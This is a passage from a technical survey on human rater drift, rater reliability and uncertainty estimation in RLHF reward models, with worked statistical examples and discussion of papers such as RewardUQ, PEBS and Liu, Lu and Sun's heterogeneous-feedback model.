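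Suppose ω is 0.1 per month, and each month's votes measure a rater's log slope with a standard error of 0.2. The measured log slope is 0 in January (a slope of 1) and −0.6 in February (a slope of 0.55). With no earlier information about the rater, a filter estimates the February slope at 0.72, because it treats part of the fall as noise. Smoothing then raises this estimate to 0.79 if the March measurement is 0, or lowers it to 0.66 if the March measurement is −0.6.

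*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) models each rater's severity in scored data as a random walk. Earlier models estimated severity separately in each period, ignoring that a rater's severity usually changes little from one period to the next. Uto's model also gives each rater a separate drift size. The default prior on drift size has a median of 0.14 per period, on a scale where severities in the first period have a standard deviation of 1 across raters. An analyst who expects many raters to drift strongly can raise the median to between 0.37 and 1.

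Drifting severity doesn't affect pairwise votes, but it can distort a preference that the developer computes from two scores the rater gave months apart.

To estimate drift, the model needs timestamps, rater identifiers and enough votes per period. Timestamps are often available in preference data, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). Measuring a slope near 1 with a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale takes about 60 votes on comparisons with a known gap of 2, or about 130 at a gap of 1. A rater who casts only 40 votes in total therefore provides almost no information about drift.

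The time periods being compared must share some comparisons, and the order of the work shouldn't depend on its difficulty. If the hardest comparisons always come last in the day, the raters will appear to tire. The mix of items can also affect judgments, because the share of a category in a sample can change how readily people apply its label. For this reason, when Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark annoying phrases for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, they kept some examples from older papers in the second batch.

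### Too much drift or too little

Suppose a rater's slope drops from 1 to 0.5 halfway through a 24-week project, and each week's votes measure the log slope with a standard error of 0.2. A model that allows no drift estimates a slope of about 0.71 throughout. The estimate's standard error is only 0.04 on the log scale, but the true value is more than eight standard errors away in every week. The model therefore gives too little weight to the early votes and too much to the later ones.

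At the other extreme, a model that allows unlimited drift treats every week separately. The standard error stays at 0.2, and a chance fluctuation in one week looks like a real change. The reward gaps are uncertain too, so if one week's comparisons happen to be unusually close, the model can easily attribute the extra disagreement to the raters.

With ω at 0.1 per week, smoothing reduces the standard error to about 0.10 in the middle of the record. But a random walk prior favors gradual change, so the estimates spread the sudden drop over neighboring weeks. The estimated slope averages 0.77 in the last week before the drop, when the true value was still 1, and 0.65 in the first week after it, when the true value was 0.5.

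An analyst can choose the amount of drift by testing which value fits or predicts the data best. Dangauthier and colleagues found that an intermediate value fitted the chess record better than assuming that a player's skill was constant or almost unrelated from year to year. Coulom tuned the drift to predict games and got about 71 Elo points a year. He also warns that using one value for everyone is inaccurate when beginners improve faster than experts. This is a reason to give each rater a separate drift size, as Uto does.

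Drift sizes estimated separately for each rater should be used with care if they affect pay. Glicko-2 estimates a volatility for each player, and Ebtekar and Liu note that this can give players a reason to lose on purpose, as some did in Pokémon Go. Raters might similarly be able to game a payment rule based on their estimated reliability.

### Practice, fatigue and replacement

A random walk describes change without explaining it. When the developer has a record of the likely cause, a more specific model works better:

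| Cause | Pattern in the votes | A suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | A rater's slope rises with experience, quickly at first | Slope depends on the number of comparisons done |
| Fatigue | A rater's slope falls during a session and recovers after a break | Slope depends on position in the session |
| New guidelines | All raters change on the same date | A jump on that date |
| Turnover | The pool changes, but individual raters don't | A separate slope for each person |
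| New AI judge version | One judge changes abruptly | A new rater for each version |

Fatigue can have a large effect in demanding work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

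Turnover can look like fatigue when a dataset has no rater identifiers. Ten raters with slopes of 1 pick the better response 88% of the time at a gap of 2. If five of them are replaced by raters with slopes of 0.5, the pool's rate falls to 81%, although no individual rater has become less accurate.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) recommends treating each version of an AI judge as a separate rater. A vendor can change the model without changing the version name. A developer who uses an outside judge can detect this by having it repeat the same set of comparisons at regular intervals.

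### Measured drift

Mou and colleagues looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%. Eighteen people's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session, and nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks. If everyone had a constant accuracy of 95%, chance would produce about one such drop. Other people stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder photographs don't explain the drops.

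Large drops in accuracy were therefore rare, affecting 0.7% of the workers, and they took different forms. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy roughly halfway through, then recovered completely. A slow random walk would describe both poorly, and a single average would hide the second worker's lapse almost entirely.

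Mou and colleagues used three of these accuracy curves to simulate experts for a system that either classifies an image itself or passes it to a person. Accounting for drift raised the system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. Most of this gain came from using the position in the session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's earlier answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, though the simulated expert followed the same curve in training and testing. The researchers had also chosen people with unusually clear drift, so the gain for a typical rater would be much smaller.

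Zhang and Esposito's data show how reviewer turnover can hide a trend. They studied an AI system that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews for problems such as long pauses and frozen video. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second, who joined on 21 May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on average.

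The raw scores showed no trend, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. Adjusted for differences between reviewers, they rose by 0.102 a month. The system had apparently improved, but a stricter reviewer joined partway through, and their lower scores offset the gain. Scores from the reviewer who was there throughout rose by a similar amount, 0.124 a month.

The second reviewer's severity wasn't quite constant either. The difference between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, more than chance would explain, but without a trend. Because both reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, a change in one's severity relative to the other's shows up directly in their scores.

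Neither study measured people's choices between AI responses. Photographs have correct labels, and the interview reviewers were checking items on a form. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss preference votes, but offer only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. They suggest that raters who work under stress or read distressing material may begin to prefer different responses, such as more emotionally validating ones. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less direct evidence about preference ranking.

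Their argument about averaging holds whether or not stress matters. Suppose two responses are equally good, but half of the votes come from raters in a state that adds 1 to the gap in favour of the more reassuring response. The more reassuring response gets 62% of the votes, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.47 in its favour, however many votes the developer collects. Shared conditions also make votes less informative. If they give any two raters' votes a correlation of 0.05, 100 raters provide only as much information as 17 independent ones.

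### When every rater moves together

Dangauthier and colleagues mention a limit of *TrueSkill Through Time* that the chess historian Rod Edwards pointed out. If two equally strong players learn the same new technique at the same time and play only each other, their results show no improvement, because results reflect the difference in skill between players, which hasn't changed. The method can therefore put players from different eras on one scale only to the extent that they don't all change together.

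Suppose raters choose the favourite 80% of the time in March and 70% of the time in September, on entirely different comparisons. The raters may have become less careful, or the newer responses may be closer in quality. We can't tell which from the votes, just as we can't for two teams that share no comparisons. Keeping the same raters links the two months only to the extent that the raters' slopes stay the same.

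A model with an independent random walk for each rater resolves the ambiguity only by assumption. If 100 raters each drift with a standard deviation of 0.1 a week, their average drifts by only 0.01 a week, or 0.05 over 25 weeks. A halving of everyone's slope would then be about 14 standard deviations from the prior mean, so the model would very confidently attribute almost all of the change to the responses. An analyst can avoid this false confidence by adding a drift term that all raters share. Without further data, the term's posterior will be about as wide as its prior, which correctly reflects how little information the votes contain about shared drift.

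Zhang and Esposito face the same limit. They state that a drift common to both reviewers would be "indistinguishable from movement in the agent" and assume that none occurred. The largest single jump in the adjusted scores, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, without any recorded change to the interviewing system. They suggest that an unrecorded software change, a vendor update or a different mix of applicants may have caused it. But the second reviewer had just joined, so it may also be that both reviewers changed how they applied the form. Rescoring some of the March recordings in August would have tested this.

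Some evidence comes from outside the reviews. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, and by 7% a month relative to the number of interviews. These declines support a real improvement over the whole period but can't explain the jump in May. That interpretation also depends on applicants being equally willing to complain throughout.

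For preference votes, the developer can have raters judge old comparisons again. If raters in September still choose the favourite in the March comparisons 80% of the time, the raters haven't changed and the newer responses are more closely matched. If they choose it 70% of the time, the raters have changed. With 500 votes in each month, the standard error of the difference is just under 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point fall. With 50 votes in each month, it is almost 9 points, which is too large to detect that fall reliably.

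A separate set of votes should decide which response counts as the favourite. If the March votes decide it, some responses will win by luck, and their share of the vote will fall in September even if nothing has changed. Giving the old comparisons to people who haven't seen them avoids the memory problem in retests, provided the developer assigns raters at random in both months. The right answers must also stay the same, so a comparison about who is president of South Africa is a poor anchor if there has been an election since March.

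The faster the pool might drift, the more often old comparisons need to be repeated. Zhang and Esposito calculate how long an evaluation stays useful by adding the drift variance for each week to the variance left after the last check. Suppose a check measures the pool's average log slope with a standard error of 0.1, the shared drift has a standard deviation of 0.05 a week, and the developer wants the standard error to stay below 0.2. The next check is due after (0.2² − 0.1²)/0.05² = 12 weeks. Their estimate for the interviewing system was about five weeks, with a range of one to 21, so such a schedule may be very approximate.

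An AI judge with stored weights can also connect the periods, because the model doesn't drift. The developer must still assume that it judges new responses as well as old ones. That assumption may fail if the newer responses contain subtler errors that the judge misses, and the gaps will then look smaller than they are.

Repeated comparisons can show that raters' standards have changed, but not which standard is better. If September raters prefer shorter answers because they have become careless about detail, the March votes are the better guide. If users' tastes have changed instead, the March votes record a preference that people no longer hold, and the developer may want to give them less weight even though the raters were careful.

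## How a rater model changes a reward model's uncertainty

Most methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty ignore which rater made each judgment. Adding raters to the model can raise, lower or leave unchanged the confidence in a ranking, depending on how the raters differ. Some of the uncertainty does not come from the raters, so modeling them will not reduce it.

### Ensembles, curvature and dropout

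The most common method is to train an ensemble of networks on the same preference data, average their scores for a response and use the standard deviation as the error bar. If five networks score a response 1.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9, its reward is 1.1 and its error bar is 0.21. The networks differ because they start from different random weights, or because each is trained on its own random resample of the votes. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) resamples the votes to train three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and treats their disagreement as a sign that a response is unlike the training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses less compute by freezing one language model and training ten output layers on top of it.

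The standard deviation across an ensemble can overstate uncertainty because rewards have no natural zero. Two networks may agree on the gap between any two responses yet score everything ten points apart. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of error-bar methods, adds a penalty that keeps each network's scores centred near zero.

The Laplace approximation needs only one network. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply it to the final layer of a reward model. They train the model as usual, then measure how sharply the loss rises when the final layer's weights move away from their best values. The flatter the loss, the more other weights fit the votes almost as well. The approximate posterior is a normal distribution with the same curvature as the loss.

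In the notation of *RewardUQ*, let z be the list of features that the frozen network passes to the final layer. The curvature H and a response's error bar u are

H = Σ σ′(d) (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ + λI

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

The sum runs over the votes, σ′(d) is the slope of the logistic curve at the fitted gap, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Each vote therefore adds information about the features in which its two responses differ. With one feature, a weak prior and 100 votes on a gap of 1, H is about 19.7 and the error bar on the gap is 0.23.

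Monte Carlo dropout also uses a single network. It makes several predictions, each with a random part of the network switched off, and uses their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, cite evidence that dropout approximates the true posterior poorly. They instead use a Kalman filter to update the network's weights along a small number of directions after each vote. On simulated control tasks, this method was at least as well calibrated as four established methods. But it describes the annotator with one temperature, which amounts to giving every rater the same slope.

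### What RewardUQ compared

*RewardUQ* tested two kinds of ensemble, a Laplace approximation, and a version of dropout. It trained each on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench. A prediction counts as confident when the error intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones. For example, suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 test pairs correctly, 40 of them confidently, and ranks the other 20 incorrectly, two of them confidently. Its score is 40/84 − 2/36, or 0.42. Each denominator mixes in a little of the other group so that accuracy also affects the score.

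The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small output networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general-purpose one, and *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have gained from this choice. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

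All four methods had good calibration results, with errors below 0.01 for the bounds on predicted vote shares, but this test is lenient. It penalises an upper bound only when the observed share is above it, and a lower bound only when the observed share is below it, so bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass. The confidence rule, in contrast, is too strict. Suppose two scores each have a standard error of 0.4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the same weights produce both scores. The standard error of the gap between them is then about 0.25, but their one-standard-error intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds 0.8.

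All of these methods estimate the uncertainty in the scores that comes from having finite data. *RewardUQ* states the usual assumption that a fixed reward function determines the probability of each vote and the rest is random. Under this assumption, every vote is an independent draw from one average rater. The comparison couldn't have tested this on people, at least not with its main training set, UltraFeedback, because an AI supplied the preferences.

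The error bars also depend little on the votes. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving σ′(d) out of H. In the one-feature example, H becomes 100 and the error bar 0.10 whether the vote was 50 to 50 or 99 to 1, because the bar now depends only on which pairs the raters compared. Even with σ′(d) included, careless voting makes the error bar slightly narrower, because it pulls the fitted gap towards zero, where the logistic curve is steepest.

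### One gap and 100 votes

The table shows how the average-rater assumption affects a ranking when the true gap between A and B is 1 and the analyst has 100 votes. The votes may all concern one comparison, or they may come from 100 similar comparisons that a network would pool, such as a bulleted answer against a plain one. The table gives the typical estimate and its standard error for three groups of raters. The last two columns divide the gap by its standard error, which measures how sure the analyst can be that A is better.

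| Raters | Raters ignored | Raters modelled | Ratio, ignored | Ratio, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have slope 0.5 | 0.50 ± 0.21 | 1.00 ± 0.41 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Half have slope 1, half 0.1 | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 1.00 ± 0.32 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Five people, 20 votes each | 1.00 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.49 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

In the first row, every rater responds equally weakly to the reward gap, and A gets about 62% of the votes. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 0.5. An analyst who knows that the slope is 0.5 doubles both the gap and its standard error. This changes the units, but not the 0.8% chance that B is really better or the predicted split of the next 100 votes. Choosing the response with the highest lower bound also gives the same answer, because every reward and error bar has doubled.

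The change of units matters when different raters handle different topics. Suppose only raters with a slope of 0.1 judged the answers about tax law. For a typical gap of 1, the ordinary fit would give 0.10 ± 0.20, which looks like a precise finding that the answers are about equally good. With the slopes included, the estimate is 1.0 ± 2.0, so the votes provide almost no information about the gap, and the ordinary error bar was ten times too small.

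In the second row, the careful half gives A 73% of its votes and the careless half gives it 52%. The ordinary fit counts all the votes equally. When the slopes are known, each vote carries information a² × p(1 − p) about the gap, where a is the rater's slope and p is the rater's chance of choosing A. The 50 careful votes contribute 9.8 and the 50 careless ones 0.12, so almost all the information comes from the careful half. The standard error is one over the square root of the total information, or 0.32.

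Including the slopes lowers the chance that B is better from 0.6% to 0.08%. An analyst who ignored them would need about 155 votes to be equally sure. Part of the original uncertainty therefore came from mixing good votes with poor ones, and including the slopes removes it without new data. The raw error bar is wider with the slopes (0.32) than without them (0.21), so comparing raw error bars can mislead.

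*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* offers a general proof that modelling unequal raters gives strictly more efficient scores than treating them as equal. Both fits must be on the same scale for this comparison. If the slopes average 1, as that method suggests, the true gap in the second row becomes 0.55 and its standard error 0.17, below the ordinary fit's 0.21.

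### Many votes from few people

The third row of the table has ordinary raters, and A gets 73% of the votes overall, but two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The chance of choosing A therefore varies from person to person, with an average of 0.73 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. One person may prefer bulleted lists nearly every time, while another is almost indifferent.

Survey statisticians have long handled this problem with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to texts written by the same people:

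design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

where ρ is the correlation and B is the number of observations per person. Here it is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8. The 100 votes are worth 100/4.8, or about 21 independent ones, and the standard error grows by √4.8, or 2.2 times. The chance that B is better rises from about one in 200,000 to 2%. Even that is optimistic, since five people give only a rough idea of how much people vary. Allowing for this with a t-distribution brings it to nearly 6%.

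More votes from the same five people would hardly help. If each person voted 200 times, their 1,000 votes would count as only 24 or 25 independent votes, and the total could never exceed 25 however often they voted. One vote each from 100 people would count as 100 independent votes.

The correlation between a rater's votes depends on what the votes have in common. For repeated votes on a single comparison, it equals the share of variance that lies between raters, and estimates from repeated judgments range from about a fifth to more than half. It should be lower across different comparisons, because a preference for short answers, for example, doesn't affect every vote. The correlation affects a reward model most when one feature recurs in many comparisons and a few prolific raters have strong views about it.

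Slopes alone won't fix this. A slope model still treats a person's 20 votes as independent once it knows the slope and the common gap. If the correlation comes from taste, the model needs a personal departure u_j from the average gap:

P(rater j prefers A) = σ(a_j (d + u_j))

An ensemble can account for the correlation between a rater's votes with less computation if each network learns from a random resample of raters, with all of each rater's votes kept together, instead of a resample of individual votes.

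AI judges' ratings can be much more strongly correlated than people's. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On the VerifyBench benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the instructions. Across all the settings tested, treating the ten ratings as independent would typically make the standard error 2.7 times too small. Using different models doesn't fully remove the correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families classified 1,000 items and tended to be wrong about the same ones, so the panel was worth about two independent judges.

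*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recalculated standard errors for Chatbot Arena to allow for correlation between votes on the same prompt, and found little change. Visitors to the Arena rarely judge the same prompt, so there was little correlation to correct for. The test grouped votes by prompt and not by person, so it doesn't show how much the most active voters' habits affect the standard errors.

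### Paying for the slopes

The second row of the table assumed that the analyst knew every slope. In practice the slopes come from the same kind of votes, and estimating them uses up some of the information. For each rater, the information left for the gap is

I_dd − I_da² / I_aa

Here I_dd is the information about the gap if the slope were known, I_aa is the information about the slope if the gap were known, and I_da measures how much a change in one could look like a change in the other.

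Suppose each of the 100 raters casts one vote on this comparison and n votes on other comparisons whose gaps are known and also equal 1. The formula then multiplies the information by n/(n + 1).

| Other votes per rater | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|
| Slopes known | 3.2 |
| 20 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| Slopes ignored | 2.5 |

By this calculation, the slopes are worth estimating once each rater has cast two other votes. Real datasets need more votes per rater, because the formula holds for large samples and the other gaps are also unknown. With only five votes, for example, maximum likelihood gives an infinite slope to a rater who agreed with the favourite every time. The efficiency proof in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate* assumes a fixed group of raters who keep voting, so it doesn't cover a developer with thousands of raters who each vote a few times. Such a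 developer can pool information across raters by giving the slopes a common prior, or by predicting them from what is known about the raters.

### Error bars under varying expertise

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) takes the second approach. In its model, a response's reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model, and a rater's slope is a weighted sum of personal characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with AI. The method alternates between the two sets of weights, updating one while holding the other fixed. It sets the weight of one characteristic to 1 to fix the common scale, which votes can't determine.

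They prove that, as the data grow, the distribution of any response's estimated reward approaches a normal distribution centered on the true value. The variance is given by the same expression as above, with matrices in place of single numbers. Liu, Lu and Sun describe the subtracted term as inflating the variance relative to a model with equal raters. More precisely, it inflates the variance relative to a model in which the slopes are known rather than estimated. The final error bar can be wider or narrower than an ordinary one, as the table of 100 votes showed.

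In simulations, 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value about 95% of the time with 600 votes and between 92% and 94% of the time with 200. The simulated votes were independent, as the theory requires, but the real data were not. Liu, Lu and Sun converted PRISM participants' scores into 42,306 preference pairs, about 28 for each of 1,500 people. If a person's votes had a correlation of only 0.05 with each other, the design effect would be 2.35 and the correct intervals would be about 50% wider.

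This makes the findings about raters less certain than they look. The estimated slopes were 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group (interval 0.277 to 0.289), and lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret such differences as differences in rationality, but they could equally mean that some groups' tastes are closer to the average that the reward model has learned.

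The intervals for gaps have a further problem. When two language models each answer a question, Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that the answers have independent origins. But the errors are not independent, because the same estimated weights score both answers. In the earlier example, with errors of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.8, adding the variances gives the gap an error of 0.57 instead of the correct 0.25. Overly wide intervals produce too many ties. In one of the paper's examples, two film reviews had rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18.

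Liu, Lu and Sun also tested whether the error bars help in choosing responses. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N answers and the reward model is used to pick one. They compared picking the answer with the highest reward to picking the one with the highest lower bound, which avoids answers whose rewards are uncertain. They used 805 prompts, up to 128 answers per prompt and four versions of the selection rule, and evaluated the chosen answers with a separate reward model. Using the lower bound did better in 17 of 20 settings. For the plain version of the rule, the improvement was between 0.7% and 2.2%.

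That result supports caution more than modelling the raters. Both choices used the same reward model with estimated slopes, so the test doesn't show whether error bars from an ordinary fit would have worked as well. Caution also didn't prevent a decline as the number of candidates grew. Under the plain rule, the average score of the chosen answers fell by 17% between N = 40 and N = 128, with or without caution.

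### Shrinking each rater's scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, takes the first route and gives the raters a common prior. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method works on scores and leaves the reward model as it is. It assumes that rater j's score for a response, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

score = α_j × reward + β_j + error

The offset β_j is severity with the sign reversed. The multiplier α_j is the number of points the rater adds for each unit of reward. It isn't quite a rater slope, because someone who uses a narrow part of the scale has a small α_j even if they are perfectly consistent.

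A line fitted to a few scores is unreliable, so Raj pulls each rater's estimate towards the population average:

shrunk α_j = ω_j × (rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (population average)

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

V_j is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate, and τ² is the true variance across raters. Empirical Bayes estimates τ² from the data by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance of the raters' estimates. The same method applies to the offsets. In PRISM, their variance across raters is 116, and a single score has an error variance of about 552. After six scores, V_j for an offset is 92 and ω_j is 0.56, so a rater who seems 12 points generous is treated as 6.7 points generous. After 60 scores, the same rater would be treated as 11.1 points generous.

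Raj fitted the method to 1,394 PRISM participants and predicted scores that it had held back.

| Method | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

The last figure is 8.58% lower than the single line's error. When Raj held back whole conversations, a stricter test, the reduction was 5.88%, compared with 8.13% for a competing method that groups users by learned types. On PluriHarms the reduction was 9.66%. Shrinkage made predictions worse for people with about three scores but better for those with five or more, whereas unshrunk lines needed about 20 scores per person to improve predictions.

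PEBS mostly removes differences in severity, or how harshly raters score. On PRISM, shrinking only the raters' offsets reduced error by 7.46%, while shrinking only their multipliers reduced it by 0.74%. Squared error fell by about 107, close to the variance of 116 between the raters' offsets. This is a real gain in certainty for a developer who works with scores, but pairwise votes already have it because a rater's severity cancels when they compare two responses.

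Raj also proves that the adjustment preserves the order of any two responses if the rater's multiplier, α_j, is positive. For example, if two responses have rewards of 1.2 and 0.7, a rater with a multiplier of 10 and an offset of 50 gets predicted scores of 62 and 57, and a rater with a multiplier of 4 and an offset of 30 gets 34.8 and 32.8. The first response scores higher with both raters. PEBS therefore can't change a reward model's accuracy on pairs or its best-of-N choices, and the measured accuracy was 68.34% with and without it. One participant had a slightly negative multiplier, but this didn't change the overall accuracy.

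The size of a gap can change, and so can the probability that the model gives to a vote. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-back pairs improved by 5.7%, though it almost didn't change for the median pair. Raj links the improvement to a minority of people with unusual offsets. This is puzzling, since offsets cancel in pairs and only the multipliers could have changed the loss.

Gap sizes also affect training. In a preregistered probe, Raj trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on either the original rewards or the adjusted ones, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The original reward collapsed once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point. The adjusted reward did not, and a judge scored the adjusted version 2.16 points higher. It isn't clear that the raters explain the difference, because rescaling the rewards amounts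 to changing the training penalty. The right comparison would be a run with the original rewards and a retuned penalty.

PEBS failed on some base models. Raj trained reward models on HelpSteer2's coherence scores, starting from four language models. PEBS cut the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small was inconclusive. The Llama and Yi reward models gave nearly the same score to every response, which left little variation for fitting a line.

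HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so these tests treated its five scoring criteria as five raters. They show that the calculation can fail when the reward model is poor, but they aren't evidence about real raters. On MultiPref, which does have real raters, Raj's formula for forecasting the benefit predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%, because preferences on a five-step scale don't fit the normal distributions the method assumes.

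### Unfamiliar responses and divided tastes

A better model of the raters adds no information about responses that none of them has seen. Suppose a reward model uses two features, length and the presence of computer code, and the weight on each has a normal prior with standard deviation 1. In all 100 training comparisons, the two responses differ in length but never in whether they contain code. The Laplace error bar is then about 0.2 for the weight on length and still 1, as in the prior, for the weight on code. Using the slopes from the second row of the table would change the error bar for length to 0.3, in different units, and leave the one for code at 1.

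This gap in the data is a likely reason why caution didn't stop the decline in best-of-N selection. Searching through more answers turns up more unusual ones. Error bars based on a linear model reflect uncertainty only about combinations of features that the frozen network represents, so they miss any flaw it doesn't represent. An ensemble of output layers on one frozen model has the same limitation.

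A rater model can produce error bars that leave out taste differences that still exist among raters. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 2 and 30% prefer B by 2, and the two groups disagree in the same way on many other comparisons. The average gap is 0.8 in favour of A, with a standard deviation across people of 1.8. With 100 votes, the ordinary fit gives a gap of 0.63 ± 0.21. A slope model fits the votes better by giving the majority a slope of 1 and the minority a slope of −1, and it gives a gap of 2.0 ± 0.31.

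The ratio of gap to error has more than doubled, from 3.0 to 6.5, yet the next person is no more likely to prefer A than before. The slope model has treated differences of opinion as rater error. A model with a separate deviation u_j for each rater would keep the average of 0.8 and estimate the spread of 1.8 separately, regardless of the number of votes.

The same question of labels arises with PEBS. Raj calls the differences it corrects calibration, meaning that people use the scale differently, but also reports that multipliers on PRISM vary mainly because people value different things, not because their ratings are noisy. Age, region, education and political orientation explained almost none of this variation, so a developer couldn't recover these values from a demographic profile. Shrinkage pulls the estimates for people with few scores most strongly towards the average. It helped 72%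 of raters and hurt 28%, and Raj recommends checking minority raters separately wherever their unusual views might matter to a decision.

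## Effects on data collection and model training

Developers collect more votes where a reward model's uncertainty is high, and they may train an AI to avoid responses whose scores are uncertain. Both policies can go wrong when the uncertainty comes from lasting disagreement between people.

### Which comparison to buy next

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, sends the next vote to the comparison with the least predictable outcome. The usual measure is the entropy of the predicted vote, which is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0 when the outcome is certain. But a vote can be unpredictable because the developer doesn't know the reward gap, or because the gap is known to be near zero. Information gain counts only the first kind of uncertainty:

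information gain = entropy of the predicted vote − average entropy if the gap were known

Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance of a vote for A in each of two comparisons. In the first, the reward gap between the responses is equally likely to be 2 or −2. If the gap were known, the better response would get 88% of votes, and the entropy of a vote would be 0.53 bits instead of 1. A vote therefore provides an average of 0.47 bits of information about the gap. In the second, the gap is already known to be 0, so a vote provides no information about it.

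Further votes on a contested comparison add little information, even though their outcomes remain uncertain. If each response's score has a normal prior with variance 1, the first vote on a new comparison provides about 0.22 bits of information about the scores. After 100 evenly split votes, the next one provides 0.007 bits, about a thirtieth as much, but its entropy is still 1 bit. If the model leans even slightly towards one response in a new comparison, uncertainty sampling chooses the contested comparison instead. It can therefore keep collecting votes indefinitely on a comparison that divides people by taste.

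Liu and colleagues list entropy, information gain and the posterior variance of the gap, which also falls as votes accumulate, among the common rules for choosing comparisons. The right rule depends on what the developer wants to learn. Someone studying how much people differ would still want votes on contested comparisons, including several from the same people.

### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the informative comparisons. Their goal is to get the order right in every comparison, so a wide error bar doesn't matter if it lies entirely on one side of zero. Their rule picks the comparison with the largest value of

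D − |estimated gap|

where D is half the width of the confidence interval. A gap of 3 ± 2 scores −1, and its order is settled. A gap of 0.2 ± 0.8 scores 0.6 and gets the next vote. A rule based only on width would choose the first.

Their rule can require far fewer votes than a width-based rule. For 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1, a width-based rule needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 votes, while theirs needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

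The same formula also shows a limit of the argument, since a gap of 0.01 would need 10,000 votes to settle and an exact tie, which the proof excludes, would never be settled. Yet ordering two responses wrongly when the gap is 0.01 loses only 0.01 of reward. A developer can avoid collecting so many votes by setting a smallest gap worth resolving. Because the model gives each response one reward for all raters, it treats a comparison that splits raters evenly as a near-tie.

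Near-ties are less useful for learning what makes responses good in general. Suppose responses differ in one feature with a true weight of 1, so the gap d equals the difference in the feature. A vote's information about the weight is d² × σ′(d), which peaks at a gap of 2.4, where 92% of votes go to the favourite. A vote at that gap provides more than seven times as much information as one at a gap of 0.5.

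Sun and colleagues, who re-examined the Bradley–Terry model for reward modelling, also argue for comparing responses that differ more in quality. If a rater's slope times the standard deviation of response quality is 1, about 67% of labels are correct. Doubling either quantity raises this to 78%. They suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which widens the typical gap in quality. But their proof assumes that accuracy depends only on this gap, and a poem and an answer to a tax question may be hard to compare even when one is much better than the other.

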